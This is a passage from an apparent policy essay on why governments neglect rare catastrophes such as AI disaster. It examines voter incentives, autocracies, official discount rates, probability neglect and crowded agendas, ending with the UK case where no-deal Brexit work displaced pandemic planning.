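The surveys suggest that voters don't oppose prevention, but they don't show that supporting it wins elections. A person may sincerely prefer prevention and still vote on the economy, in which case a politician who prepared for a flood gains no votes for it.

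Voters' lack of information best explains why the election results and the surveys conflict. Gilens and colleagues told respondents what the governor had done, while the voters in the county data had to find out for themselves about a programme that cost a dollar or two per person. Healy and Malhotra found that larger preparedness projects won no more votes than small ones, which counts somewhat against this explanation. But they had no measure of media coverage, and a large project can go unreported.

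One programme suggests that voters may reward disaster preparation when it is publicised. In the late 1990s, Project Impact gave 57 American communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters together with local businesses and community leaders. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in vote share for the Democrats, who held the presidency, was 1.9 percentage points more favourable in the counties with grants than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, because the counties may have differed in other ways.

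If prevention is so popular, ambitious politicians should have discovered long ago that they could win votes by advertising it. They may not have because they misjudge what voters want. Correcting that mistake probably wouldn't be enough, though, since the legislators surveyed by Anderson and colleagues said they respond less even to voters who are paying attention. Alternatively, politicians may judge voters correctly, and support for prevention may be wide but too weak to decide many votes.

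Short is more optimistic. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), he says officials are wrong to fear punishment for spending on prevention. He adds that a backlash is unlikely if the spending is not wasteful, both parties support it, and officials explain why it is needed. However, voters in Gailmard and Patty's model would struggle to check whether the spending is wasteful.

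Politicians seem to gain little from preparing, as the electoral explanation claims, but that explanation seems wrong if it means that voters don't want them to prepare. The problem appears to be mostly missing information and partly that politicians underestimate their voters.

The missing information is harder to supply for AI. Anderson and colleagues found that telling people about past disaster losses can increase their support for preparedness, but there has been no AI catastrophe, so nobody can cite past losses or a figure like the $93 billion that preparation might have saved in Katrina.

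### Rulers who face no elections

If elections were the main obstacle, rulers who don't face them should prepare better. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) that a ruler who expects to stay for decades benefits from the country's future prosperity, because he can go on taxing it. But Olson also pointed out that a ruler who may soon lose power has reason to take what he can now. Dictators can be in that position, since a coup could end their rule at any time.

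Comparisons between countries don't favour dictators. In *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (2005), Matthew Kahn studied 73 countries from 1980 to 2002 and found that democracies suffered fewer deaths from natural disasters. Deaths are an imperfect measure of planning, because they also depend on rescue and medical care after the event. Earthquakes are a better test, since most victims die in buildings that stricter construction rules could have made safer. In *Earthquake Propensity and the Politics of Mortality Prevention* (2011), Keefer, Neumayer and Plümper found higher death tolls under corrupt governments and in autocracies whose ruling parties were weakly organized. A well-organized party can outlast its leader, so its members may have reason to care what happens after he has gone.

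These studies suggest that removing elections does not by itself make governments plan further ahead. They can't isolate the effect of elections, because democracies also tend to have freer newspapers and less corruption. A free press seems to matter in its own right. Healy and Malhotra cite Besley and Burgess's finding that Indian politicians respond more aggressively to crises where the media are more active. None of this work deals with a danger that has never occurred. A long-serving ruler would have few advantages against such a danger, since even one who stays for twenty years has an 82% chance of never seeing an event with a 1% yearly probability.

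Individuals and companies also prepare too little, although they don't have to win votes. *The Problem of Prevention* (Benoît and Dubra, 2007) argues that insufficient care often follows from rational calculation, for instance when people understand the risk poorly and have had good experiences so far. Part of what looks like a failure of democracy may therefore be a more general difficulty with rare events.

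Politicians in the same country can face very different electoral pressure, and comparing them avoids some of the problems of comparing countries. *Hurricanes, Climate Change Policies and Electoral Accountability*, by Gagliarducci, Paserman and Patacchini, examines members of the US Congress whose districts had been hit by a hurricane. In the following year these members were more likely to support bills for stricter environmental regulation, and the change lasted. It occurred mainly among members with safe seats and was associated with a loss of votes at later elections.

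This is better evidence for the electoral explanation than the comparison with dictatorships. Environmental regulation divides the parties far more than flood defences do, so the lost votes don't necessarily contradict the surveys on prevention. But binding rules for AI companies may be more like environmental regulation than flood defences, because both impose costs on particular businesses. All members of the House of Representatives serve two-year terms, so their risk of defeat, rather than the length of their terms, probably explains why some acted and others didn't.

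## The case that discount rates are the cause

Even officials who never face an election have to compare costs this year with losses that may come decades later. Governments set a discount rate for this comparison, and a high enough rate makes almost any distant loss look trivial. If that is why governments do little about AI catastrophe, a finance ministry could solve much of the problem by lowering the rate.

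The standard method is exponential discounting, in which the same percentage comes off every year and the markdowns compound. If r is the discount rate, a loss t years away counts today as:

loss ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ

### The Ramsey rule

Economists often derive r from a formula named after Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician who worked on saving in the 1920s:

r = δ + μg

The first term, δ, is pure time preference, the discount applied to a benefit only because it comes later. It would apply even if people in the future were as rich as people today. The term g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and μ measures how quickly an extra pound loses its value to people as they get richer. If μ is 1, an extra pound adds half as much well-being for someone who consumes twice as much.

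Because of the growth part of the formula, even a government that cared equally about present and future generations would discount a future pound. At 2% growth, consumption doubles in about 35 years, so a pound that arrives then adds half the well-being it would add now.

British officials add another term. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) supplements the Green Book, the British government's manual for appraising projects. It sets δ at 0.5%, μ at 1 and g at 2%, and adds 1% for catastrophic risk:

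0.5% + 1% + (1 × 2%) = 3.5%

The extra 1% covers unpredictable events, such as natural disasters, that appraisals normally leave out. It also includes a small premium because most projects pay off best when the country is already doing well.

These values are uncertain. The estimates that HM Treasury cites range from 0% to 1% for pure time preference, from 1 to 1.5 for μ, and from 1.7% to 2.2% for past growth in consumption. The lowest figures together give a discount rate of 2.7%, and the highest give 5.3%. A pound lost a century from now is worth 7 pence today at the lower rate and about half a penny at the higher one.

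### The rates in force

In the United States, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the discount rates. In Circular A-4, it tells agencies how to analyse new regulations. The 2003 version has them use both 3% and 7%, according to the National Law Review. EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* explains that the lower rate is for effects on consumption and the higher one is for effects on investment.

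In November 2023, OMB replaced its 3% and 7% discount rates with a single rate of 2%, which fell gradually to 1.1% for effects in 2164 to 2172. President Trump's Executive Order 14192 revoked the 2023 circular, and OMB brought back the 2003 version in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. American regulators are therefore using 3% and 7% again.

A separate circular, A-94, covers federal spending programmes. OMB's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) revoked the 2023 version of this circular too and restored the 1992 version. Under A-94, OMB (2026) has since published rates of 3.4% to 4.1%, but these are forecasts of market interest rates that include inflation. They are for decisions such as whether to lease or buy a building, and they do not replace the 3% and 7% rates for regulations.

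Britain's Green Book uses a discount rate that falls over time. In the February 2026 guidance, the rate is 3.5% for the first 30 years, 3% for years 31 to 75, and 2.5% for years 76 to 125. The rate falls because the right rate is uncertain. If it is equally likely to be 1% or 5%, a pound in 100 years is worth either 37 pence or less than a penny today. The average, about 19 pence, corresponds to a steady rate of 1.7%, well below the 3% midpoint. Since 2018, according to HM Treasury, the calculations have stopped at 125 years, so they exclude later losses.

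For effects on health and life, the guidance uses a lower rate, which starts at 1.5% and falls to about 1.1%. This rate leaves out the growth term because an extra year of life does not become less valuable to people as they get richer.

The main British rate had stood at 3.5% since 2003. The 2026 Budget cut it to 3%, the University of York (2026) reports, after a review by two economists. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, argued that 2% growth was out of date and proposed 1.5%, with μ at 1.25. They also subtracted half a point for the possibility of rare economic disasters:

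0.5% + (1.25 × 1.5%) − 0.5% = 1.875%

They set this part of the rate at 2% after comparing it with bond yields, a survey and other countries' guidance, and added 1 percentage point because the benefits of an average project are risky.

Their treatment of disasters is more relevant to AI. They recommended a rate of only 1.5% for "social insurance", meaning projects that bring the most benefit when society is in serious trouble, because money is worth more to people a disaster has made poor. Their examples are pandemic preparedness and counter-terrorism. They don't mention AI catastrophe, but protection against one that left many survivors would fit the description. Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part.

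### What a dollar of future loss is worth today

| Rate | 5 years | 10 years | 30 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% (US, higher rate) | 71¢ | 51¢ | 13¢ | 3¢ | 0.1¢ |
| 3% (US, lower rate) | 86¢ | 74¢ | 41¢ | 23¢ | 5¢ |
| 2% (US, 2023 version, without its later decline) | 91¢ | 82¢ | 55¢ | 37¢ | 14¢ |
| 3.5% falling to 2.5% (UK, February 2026) | 84¢ | 71¢ | 36¢ | 20¢ | 5¢ |
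| 1.5% falling to 1.1% (UK, health and life) | 93¢ | 86¢ | 64¢ | 50¢ | 28¢ |

The choice of discount rate matters much more for a catastrophe a century away than for one five years away. If the danger lay 100 years ahead, the imaginary measure's $10 trillion benefit would be worth $1.4 trillion today at a 2% rate, but only about $12 billion at 7%. If the danger lay five years ahead, the benefit would be worth $9.1 trillion at 2% and $7.1 trillion at 7%.

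A high official discount rate is therefore a good explanation for why governments ignore distant dangers, but a poor one for why they ignore near ones. Even the 7% rate only halves the weight given to a loss ten years away, while published estimates of AI risk differ by a factor of ten or more. Shulman and Thornley's ten-year package passed its cost-benefit test even at 7%.

### Official rates and actual impatience

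The discount rate in a manual shows how analysts are supposed to weigh the future, but a cabinet can approve a 2% rate and then set budgets as if nothing after the next election mattered.

Individuals discount the future much more steeply than the manuals recommend. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites a review of experiments in which adults discounted future rewards at about 33% a year on average, compared with roughly 5% in models of whole economies. At 33%, a dollar in ten years is worth about 6 cents today. People also tend to discount hyperbolically, which means a delay starting today bothers them more than an equally long delay starting years from now. But the experimental estimates vary widely, and they measure private choices rather than decisions by officials.

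Spending on natural disasters gives a rough idea of how impatient a government would have to be to reject preparedness. Healy and Malhotra estimate that an extra dollar of preparedness saves $7. Even if those savings came eight years after the spending, a government would need a discount rate above 28% to reject it. At the low end of their estimate, and counting the savings from later election cycles, the rate would still need to be well above 7%.

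Official discount rates can't explain governments' neglect of preparedness. A discount rate of 28% a year could, but that figure is inferred from the neglect, so using it as the explanation would be circular. A politician who did not personally discount the future but won no votes for preparedness would make the same choices.

Recent changes in official discount rates offer another, weaker test. OMB lowered its rates in late 2023 and restored the old ones in 2025, while CAISI's budget did not change. Britain built up its much larger institute while its main rate was still 3.5%. Budgets can stay the same for many reasons, and Congress, which sets CAISI's budget, does not have to follow OMB's circulars. But that is also a reason to doubt that changing the circulars would raise AI safety spending much.

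### Whether the danger itself makes people impatient

Growiec and Prettner argue that the risk of extinction belongs in the discount rate. If humanity faces the same chance of extinction, M, every year, the chance that anybody is alive to enjoy a benefit after t years is (1 − M)ᵗ. The benefit should therefore count for only that fraction of what it would be worth today. This amounts to exponential discounting at a rate of about M, even for somebody with no pure time preference.

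A selfish person also adds the yearly chance of dying from ordinary causes to their discount rate. People who care about their descendants have less reason to do so, because their children can enjoy what they don't live to see. If the population stays constant and people care as much about their descendants as about themselves, ordinary mortality drops out of the rate completely. M remains, because extinction would leave no descendants to benefit.

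Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who come to believe the danger is greater will become more impatient. They will then invest less in averting it, which makes extinction even more likely. Greater impatience could also make a race for AI more attractive, if the gains from leading come before any catastrophe.

How much AI risk adds to the discount rate depends on the risk estimate. Ord's estimate of a 10% risk from AI over a century is about 0.1% a year, which would raise a 3% discount rate to 3.1%. Hinton's estimate of 10% within a decade is about 1% a year, as much as HM Treasury already allows for all catastrophic risks combined.

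The argument also depends on the danger being the same every year and impossible to change. In a variant where everyone knows the date of extinction, the danger disappears from the discount rate. Benefits before that date are discounted only for ordinary mortality, and benefits after it are worth nothing.

The assumption that nobody can change the danger is more important. It makes sense for a railway, which is worth less if there may be nobody alive to use it. But a successful safety programme makes people more likely to survive, and the model doesn't include one.

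A simple extension shows what happens when people can reduce the danger. Suppose each year of human survival is worth 1 unit and people discount at 2% for other reasons. The whole future is then worth roughly:

1 ÷ (2% + M)

The following table shows the benefit of a measure that permanently halves the risk.

| Yearly extinction risk | Value of the future | Value after halving the risk | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
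| 0.1% | 47.6 | 48.8 | 1.2 |
| 1% | 33.3 | 40.0 | 6.7 |
| 5% | 14.3 | 22.2 | 7.9 |
| 10% | 8.3 | 14.3 | 6.0 |

When the risk rises from 0.1% to 1% a year, halving it becomes more than five times as valuable, the opposite of what the paradox suggests. The gain shrinks only when the risk is very high.

The paradox does hold for a measure that cuts the yearly risk by a fixed number of percentage points. Going from 1% to 0.9% adds about 1.1 units, while going from 10% to 9.9% adds only 0.07. In the more dangerous world, people who survive this year will probably die in a later one, so saving them achieves less. But if the danger lasts only a decade and survivors are then safe, removing a 10% chance of extinction is worth ten times as much as removing a 1% chance.

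Growiec and Prettner accept that people would approve a measure if they believed it would lower the risk. They call this the only exception, but it covers almost any AI safety measure worth proposing. The rest of the paradox is fairly ordinary. People who think they are in danger and don't believe anything will help have little reason to save for the future. The paper is a mathematical argument and offers no evidence that people who learn about extinction risks become less patient.

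The risk of disasters that people survive lowers the discount rate, unlike the risk of extinction, which raises it. It makes sense to set more aside now for people who may be much poorer in the future, so Freeman and Groom subtract half a percentage point for such disasters. AI catastrophe includes both extinction and events with many survivors, so it can push the rate in either direction.

### Whether governments should discount lives

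In his Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh accepts the usual discount rates for income and consumption but objects to applying them to the survival of future generations. He says a 5% rate would make Christopher Columbus's life worth more than the lives of all 8 billion people alive today, which few people would accept. His arithmetic is correct, since 5% compounded over 500 years makes one life equal to about 39 billion later ones.

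Much of his objection is compatible with the economists' case for positive rates. The main argument for discounting money is that later generations will probably be richer, and the British rate for health and life already excludes that effect. Freeman and Groom would abolish the separate rate and instead let the monetary value of health rise by about 2% a year. Discounting at 3% while that value rises by 2% discounts future lives by only about 1% a year.

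Discounting for the chance that humanity won't survive is also hard to object to, because it doesn't treat later lives as worth less. The disagreement is over pure time preference, which does. At HM Treasury's rate of 0.5%, one life today equals about 12 lives in 500 years, which is far less shocking than 39 billion but still unequal.

CETEx, a research centre that responded to the British review, wanted pure time preference set at zero because any higher value favours present generations over future ones, which it considers difficult to justify morally (CETEx 2026). Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of the economics of climate change reached a similar view about policies that irreversibly transfer wealth from the future to the present. Under the February 2026 guidance, officials should therefore repeat any appraisal that extends more than 50 years ahead, leaving out pure time preference the second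 time.

But people do care more about the present, and a democratic government can reasonably reflect what its citizens want. Freeman and Groom keep the 0.5% based on expert opinion and the best available evidence, though they admit that good estimates of society's preferences are scarce. They would drop the second calculation and show ministers the undiscounted costs and benefits for each period, so that ministers can discuss fairness separately. Citizens' preferences are a better justification for patience or impatience about their own lives than about the lives of people who can't vote yet.

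There is also a technical argument for discounting lives as well as costs. If officials discount only costs, a programme that could save the same number of people at the same price in any year always looks better if delayed another year, because delay lowers only the discounted cost, so they would postpone it forever. But this doesn't apply to a danger with a deadline, since a programme that starts after the catastrophe saves nobody.

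Even a zero discount rate would not settle how much extinction matters. Leigh distinguishes the total view, which counts the loss of all the worthwhile lives that would have followed, from person-affecting views, which hold that people who never exist lose nothing. Someone with a strict person-affecting view would give those lives no weight at any discount rate.

The dispute over discount rates has little practical effect for people already alive if the danger is close. A pure time preference of 0.5% a year reduces the value of a life by only about 5% over ten years.

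## The case that officials and voters mishandle small probabilities

Discounting reduces the weight an official gives to a loss ten years away, but an official who treats a 5% chance of that loss as zero gives it no weight. Probability neglect could therefore explain inaction even when the loss could come soon.

The term "probability neglect" covers two opposite mistakes. The legal scholar Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, used it mainly for overreaction. He argued that when an outcome stirs strong feelings, people focus on how bad it would be and overlook how unlikely it is, as many Americans did when they stopped flying after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The opposite mistake is to treat a small probability as zero and take no precautions. Only the second mistake could explain why governments do little about AI catastrophe, since the first would push them to do too much.

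### Overreaction to vivid dangers

Sunstein's clearest evidence is an experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee. They asked people how much they would pay to avoid taking part in a study that might cost them $20. The median answer was $1 when the chance of losing the money was 1%, and $18 when it was 99%. Other people imagined a study that might give them a painful but harmless electric shock. They would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of the shock and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance.

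Sunstein also asked 83 law students how much they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Students told that the risk was 1 in 100,000 offered $221 on average, while those told it was 1 in a million offered $104, so a tenfold difference in risk only about doubled the payment. A gruesome description of the cancer seemed to make students even less sensitive to the odds, though that difference was not statistically significant.

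If leaders felt about AI as these people felt about the shock, they would spend heavily to avoid even a 0.1% chance of catastrophe. They don't, so the danger apparently doesn't frighten them in this way. Sunstein also allows that focusing on the worst case can be sensible when nobody can assign a probability, so someone who is alarmed about AI isn't necessarily neglecting the odds.

### Prospect theory and stated odds

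Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, describes how people choose between gambles. It replaces each probability with a decision weight, which measures how much an outcome influences the choice. This weight is separate from what the person believes the probability to be, so someone can know that the chance of a loss is 5% and still choose as if it were higher.

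Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave a formula for the weight w of a loss with probability p:

w = p^δ ÷ [p^δ + (1 − p)^δ]^(1/δ)

If δ is 1, the weight equals the probability. Tversky and Kahneman estimated δ at 0.69 for losses, which makes small probabilities count for more than they should and large ones for less. For a 5% chance:

0.127 ÷ (0.127 + 0.965)^1.45 = 11%

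By the same formula, a 4% chance has a weight of 9.7%, and a 90% chance has a weight of 77%.

The imaginary country's measure cuts the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 4%. The decision weight on catastrophe falls by 1.4 percentage points, so a government that followed the formula would value the measure at about $14 trillion instead of $10 trillion. Prospect theory therefore predicts that governments will do too much about AI catastrophe if they accept the stated odds.

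The formula does contain one reason for inaction. Eliminating a 1% danger lowers the weight by 4 points, almost three times as much as reducing a 5% danger to 4%, so people will pay extra for certainty. Wagner and Zeckhauser (2011), in *Climate Policy*, saw this as an obstacle to action on global warming, because nobody can honestly promise that a policy will rule out disaster. AI safety research has the same disadvantage. But partial protection is less attractive only in comparison with complete protection, and the formula still values it more than the reduction in risk justifies.

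### Learning from experience

People who learn the odds from experience tend to make the opposite mistake. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 students in Israel a series of choices between gambles. In one, the students could lose 3 points, worth two cents each, for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32. The certain loss was slightly better on average.

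Half of the students read these odds on a screen. The others saw only two buttons, and each press showed one possible result. They could press as often as they liked before making a single choice for real money. Of those who read the odds, 64% took the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who learned from the buttons. Most of the second group gambled that the rare loss would not happen.

Many of the students had probably never seen the rare event. Across all the problems, the typical student pressed the buttons about 15 times, or roughly seven times for each option. The chance that seven presses all miss a 10% event is 0.9 to the seventh power, or 48%. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, explain that Fox and Hadar objected to the finding because it reflected sampling, not psychology. If someone has never seen a loss, we can't conclude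 that they gave it too little weight.

Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*. People choose differently when they read the odds than when they learn them from experience, and small samples were the largest cause of this difference. Some difference remained even when researchers almost eliminated sampling error, but its size depended on the kind of choice.

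The dispute about sampling hardly matters for AI catastrophe, because no one's sample contains a case. A minister has read risk estimates, but she has also lived through years in which AI improved and nothing terrible happened. Hertwig and colleagues describe a similar conflict over vaccination. Parents can read that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure after a common vaccine, while few doctors have seen such a case. The doctors are right to be calm because they have seen many patients, but the minister can infer much less from her experience, since the AI systems that worry researchers are more capable than any she has seen.

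The experiments don't show whether researchers' estimates or her own experience would influence a minister more. Participants have no reason to doubt the odds they read in a laboratory, but a minister has plenty of reasons to doubt a survey of AI researchers. Most ministers probably trust their own experience more.

### Thresholds and insurance

Howard Kunreuther, an economist who studied why people in flood and earthquake zones go without insurance, argued that they ignore a hazard if its probability falls below a threshold of concern. In experiments Sunstein describes, people would pay little or nothing for insurance when the chance of a loss was low enough, but far more than the expected loss when the chance was above a certain level. Real purchases follow a similar pattern, with the share of people who have earthquake cover rising sharply after an earthquake and then declining as memories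 fade.

People also have trouble telling one small probability from another. Kunreuther and his co-authors found that people would pay about the same average premium for risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million. Each person saw only one of the risks, which made that risk hard to judge. But Sunstein cites other studies in which people saw several probabilities side by side and still paid them little attention.

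Whether people take a danger seriously can depend on the period the estimate covers. In one study, 90% of people said they wouldn't wear a seat belt if the chance of dying in an accident was 0.00000025 per trip. Over 40,000 trips, or about two a day for 55 years, that adds up to 1%. Similarly, a 10% chance of AI catastrophe over a century is only about 0.4% per four-year term if the danger is constant. An official who considers the danger one term at a time may dismiss it, even if she would take it seriously over her grandchildren's lifetimes.

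Governments have to ignore risks below some probability. In a 2005 review of Posner's book *Catastrophe*, the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener noted that the number of imaginable disasters grows without limit as their probability approaches zero, and no government can prepare for all of them. A government's threshold should be much lower than a person's, though. In Sunstein's example, an individual can sensibly ignore a 1-in-500,000 risk, but if 200 million people face it, about 400 will suffer the harm.

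### Insensitivity to the number of lives

An official can also take the probability seriously but still underestimate the loss. Sunstein cites a study of road injuries in which people would pay only 20% more to lower their risk by 12 in 100,000 than by 4 in 100,000. In a city of a million, the larger reduction would prevent 120 injuries and the smaller one 40. In a chapter on biases in judging global risks, Yudkowsky (2008) describes a survey about chlorinated drinking water in which a 600-fold increase in the stated death rate only quadrupled what people would pay.

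This insensitivity can affect a cost-benefit analysis by lowering the value assigned to each life. Wiener explains that Posner valued each life lost to a very unlikely catastrophe at $50,000, when the US government was using about $7 million for health regulations. Posner reasoned that people would pay almost nothing to avoid such remote dangers, and he wanted to show that precautions were worthwhile even at that value. It would make the imaginary country's measure worth $50 billion instead of $10 trillion. According to Wiener, Posner recognized that economic theory doesn't support the lower value, because the value of a statistical life barely changes as a small risk becomes smaller.

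### Evidence from officials

Most of these experiments tested students or members of the public. Wagner and Zeckhauser suspect that most leaders would also treat a 1-in-a-million chance of a climate disaster much like a 1-in-100 chance. But officials have analysts to do the arithmetic, so they may make fewer mistakes than people answering a survey alone.

Across ten studies with 5,342 participants, Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (*Crying wolf*, 2024) found that people hesitate to warn about unlikely but large dangers because they fear blame if nothing happens. Local policymakers and AI researchers showed the same reluctance. People were more reluctant when they would be the only one giving the warning, or when the danger was speculative.

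This differs from probability neglect, because people who keep quiet for this reason understand the odds quite well. If the chance of a disaster is 5%, someone who warns of it will look like an alarmist 95 times in 100. The finding therefore gives more support to the view that officials respond to blame than to the view that they mishandle small probabilities. Caviola and colleagues suggest letting experts give warnings anonymously, which would reduce the blame but would not change the judgment of an official who treats 5% as zero.

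### Wiener's tragedy of the uncommons

The tragedy of the commons is the overuse of a shared resource, such as a fishery, by people who each gain from taking more. Societies often solve this problem because shrinking catches and rising prices warn them in time to agree on limits. Wiener (2016) argued in *The tragedy of the uncommons* that rare catastrophes are harder to manage because nobody can learn from experience. The disaster may come without a gradual decline to warn people, and there may be no second chance.

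*The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's summary of Wiener's lecture on the subject, lists three causes of neglect. People can't easily recall an example of something that has never happened. They become numb to very large numbers of victims. The threat of punishment deters less than usual, since a large enough catastrophe could destroy the courts that would hold someone responsible.

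In his earlier review, Wiener had noted the difficulty that psychologists such as Paul Slovic find people often exaggerate rare and dreaded risks. He answered in 2016 that the public tends to worry more than experts about memorable disasters, but less than experts about unprecedented ones. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant shows how quickly opinion can change. According to Wagner and Zeckhauser, it killed no one directly but effectively stopped the building of new American nuclear plants for three decades.

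The argument applies most clearly to an AI catastrophe that happens suddenly. If smaller accidents come first, governments could learn from them, as they do when fish catches shrink. But they could also underestimate how much worse a later accident could be. Wagner and Zeckhauser point out that the deadliest earthquake between 1990 and 2005 killed about 283,000 people, more than three times as many as the next deadliest.

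### Whether 5% is a small probability

A 5% chance of catastrophe is enormous by the standards of safety regulation. Sunstein based the arsenic risks in his experiment, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, on the kind of choices the US Environmental Protection Agency faced. A 5% risk is 5,000 times the larger of these. In 1980, four justices of the US Supreme Court wrote that the workplace safety agency must show a "significant" risk before it regulates. As an example, they said a reasonable person might well consider a 1-in-1,000 chance of death significant.

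Even the lowest forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel is higher than the arsenic risks. Assuming slow AI progress, the panel's median expert gave a 0.08% chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2030. For an average person, that is at least an 8 in 100,000 chance of death.

This objection shows that officials can't consistently dismiss AI catastrophe as too unlikely to regulate. They may still mishandle the probability, because people can mishandle even a 5% or 10% chance. Most of the button-pressing students, for example, risked a loss that had a 10% probability.

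The objection does suggest that officials may be held back by something other than the size of the number. They may be unable to imagine a disaster without precedent or to grasp so large a loss, or they may distrust the estimate. Regulators can check a cancer risk against animal tests and medical records, but they have no comparable way to check a survey of AI researchers. Philippe Colo's *Cassandra's Curse* models forecasts of rare events as expert advice that the audience can't verify. An expert who wants people to take precautions has a reason to exaggerate, and listeners who know this may discount an honest warning.

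Distrust of researchers' estimates is a weaker reason to reject a cheap proposal, such as $100 million a year for AI safety, than an expensive one. An official could believe the estimates are a hundred times too high and still approve that sum.

An experiment could separate these explanations by asking officials how much they would spend on a danger and changing one detail at a time.

| What holds officials back | What the experiment should find |
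|---|---|
| The probability seems too small | Spending rises when officials read "10% a century" instead of "0.4% a term" |
| There is no precedent | Spending rises when a similar disaster has happened before, even if the stated odds are the same |
| They distrust the estimate | Spending rises when the same odds come from forecasters with a good record |
| The loss is too large to grasp | Spending is about the same for a million deaths as for a billion |

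A real AI accident would be a less useful test. Governments might spend more afterwards because the danger had become easier to imagine, or because the accident had given them good evidence that the estimates were right.

Asteroids offer a rough comparison. Scientists can use traces of past collisions to estimate how often large ones strike, so officials have less reason to distrust the odds, but nobody alive has seen one cause a mass extinction. NASA was spending only $4 million a year on mapping dangerous asteroids when Posner wrote about them. This suggests that the lack of a remembered disaster can lead to neglect even when the estimate is fairly good. But a large impact is far less likely in any given decade than an AI catastrophe is by most published estimates, so the low spending might partly reflect the odds.

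## The case that urgent business crowds out rare dangers

An official who believes a risk estimate and wants to act on it still has to find the time. Ministers and presidents personally decide only a small share of what their governments do, and many of those decisions have deadlines.

Suppose a severe pandemic has a 2% chance of starting in any given year. The chance that it starts in a particular week is about 1 in 2,600, so a minister who puts off the pandemic plan by a week will almost certainly do no harm. A strike or a failing hospital gets visibly worse in a week, so she deals with that first. The following week she faces new urgent matters and the same choice. If she keeps making this sensible-looking choice for five years, the chance that a pandemic starts before the plan is ready is nearly 10%.

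If an official has time for ten decisions a week, the tenth most urgent matter sets the threshold, and everything less urgent waits. This threshold depends on how much else is going on, so the same danger can get attention in a quiet year and none in a busy one. Kunreuther's threshold of concern depends instead on how likely people think a danger is.

Civil servants decide much of what reaches ministers. Matt Hancock, Britain's health secretary when Covid-19 arrived, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that it was vital to escalate the things a minister needs to see. Ministers may therefore not hear about rare dangers because unelected officials chose not to escalate them.

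### Long neglect and sudden bursts

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones described how a government handles thousands of subjects at once by leaving each one to specialists, such as an agency, a few legislators and the industry concerned. Presidents and legislatures as a whole can follow only a few subjects at a time, so most policies change little for years. When a subject does get their attention, people with different views get involved, and policy can change a great deal in a short time.

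One of their examples was American nuclear power, which specialists promoted with little opposition for about two decades after the Second World War. Critics then took their safety concerns to courts, state regulators and other congressional committees, and the industry lost its political support. Jones and Baumgartner later found a similar pattern in federal budgets. Most yearly changes are tiny, a few are enormous, and moderate changes are rarer than they would be if the changes followed a bell curve.

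If urgent business crowds out rare dangers, a small budget for AI safety may mean only that nobody senior has looked at the subject recently, not that officials have considered the danger and judged it small.

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described how such bursts end. The public becomes alarmed about a newly discovered problem and is confident that somebody can solve it. People then realise what a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements causing the problem. Their interest fades and shifts to another problem. But Downs thought that the agencies and programmes created during the burst often survive it, so the problem still gets more attention than it did before.

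AI's rise up government agendas in 2026 could follow the same course. Many voters and companies benefit from AI, so enthusiasm for restricting it might fade quickly once people see what they would give up. Downs gave no timetable, though, and his cycle is more a description of past issues than a rule for every issue.

### How no-deal planning displaced pandemic planning

In October 2016 the British government ran Exercise Cygnus, a simulation of a severe influenza pandemic. It showed that the country's plans were inadequate, and officials drew 22 lessons from it. A new Pandemic Flu Readiness Board was supposed to finish acting on them by 2018. By then the government was also preparing, under the codename Operation Yellowhammer, for a possible no-deal exit from the European Union, which threatened supplies of food and medicine.

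The Civil Contingencies Secretariat, which coordinated emergency planning across government, told a minister in January 2019 that it had paused everything except no-deal Brexit planning and a few essential activities, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*. Civil Service World's *DHSC perm sec admits ‘ready for flu, ready for anything’ shortcomings* reports that the health department moved about 70 staff to no-deal work. In *Report could highlight the impact of Brexit on pandemic*, the BBC's Jim Reed counted almost 20 pandemic-planning workstreams that the department had slowed, paused or stopped. The Inquiry's report, ITV News' *Covid-19 Inquiry* (2023) and The Independent identify some of the affected work.

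| Pandemic work | What happened |
|---|---|
| UK Pandemic Flu Readiness Board | No meetings for a year up to November 2019 |
| Scotland's equivalent board | No meetings between November 2018 and June 2019, because officials were unavailable, busy with no-deal planning, or both |
| Helping adult social care cope with a pandemic | On a list of work "not prioritised" in November 2019 |
| Review of the 2011 flu pandemic strategy | On the same list, and incomplete when Covid-19 arrived |
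| Northern Ireland's guidance on surges in patients | On hold throughout 2019 and not resumed before Covid-19 |
| National guidance on emergency preparedness | Update disrupted by no-deal planning |

Emma Reed, the civil servant in charge of emergency preparedness at the health department, told the Inquiry that she had chosen by comparing "where is the real and considerable threat" with the "risk of a threat", ITV News reports. Neither danger was certain, and the no-deal exit never happened, but only the exit had a date. Pandemic flu already had the highest official priority, but this did not protect its staffing. Hancock testified that it was a Tier 1 risk and that he received a briefing on his responsibilities on his first day.

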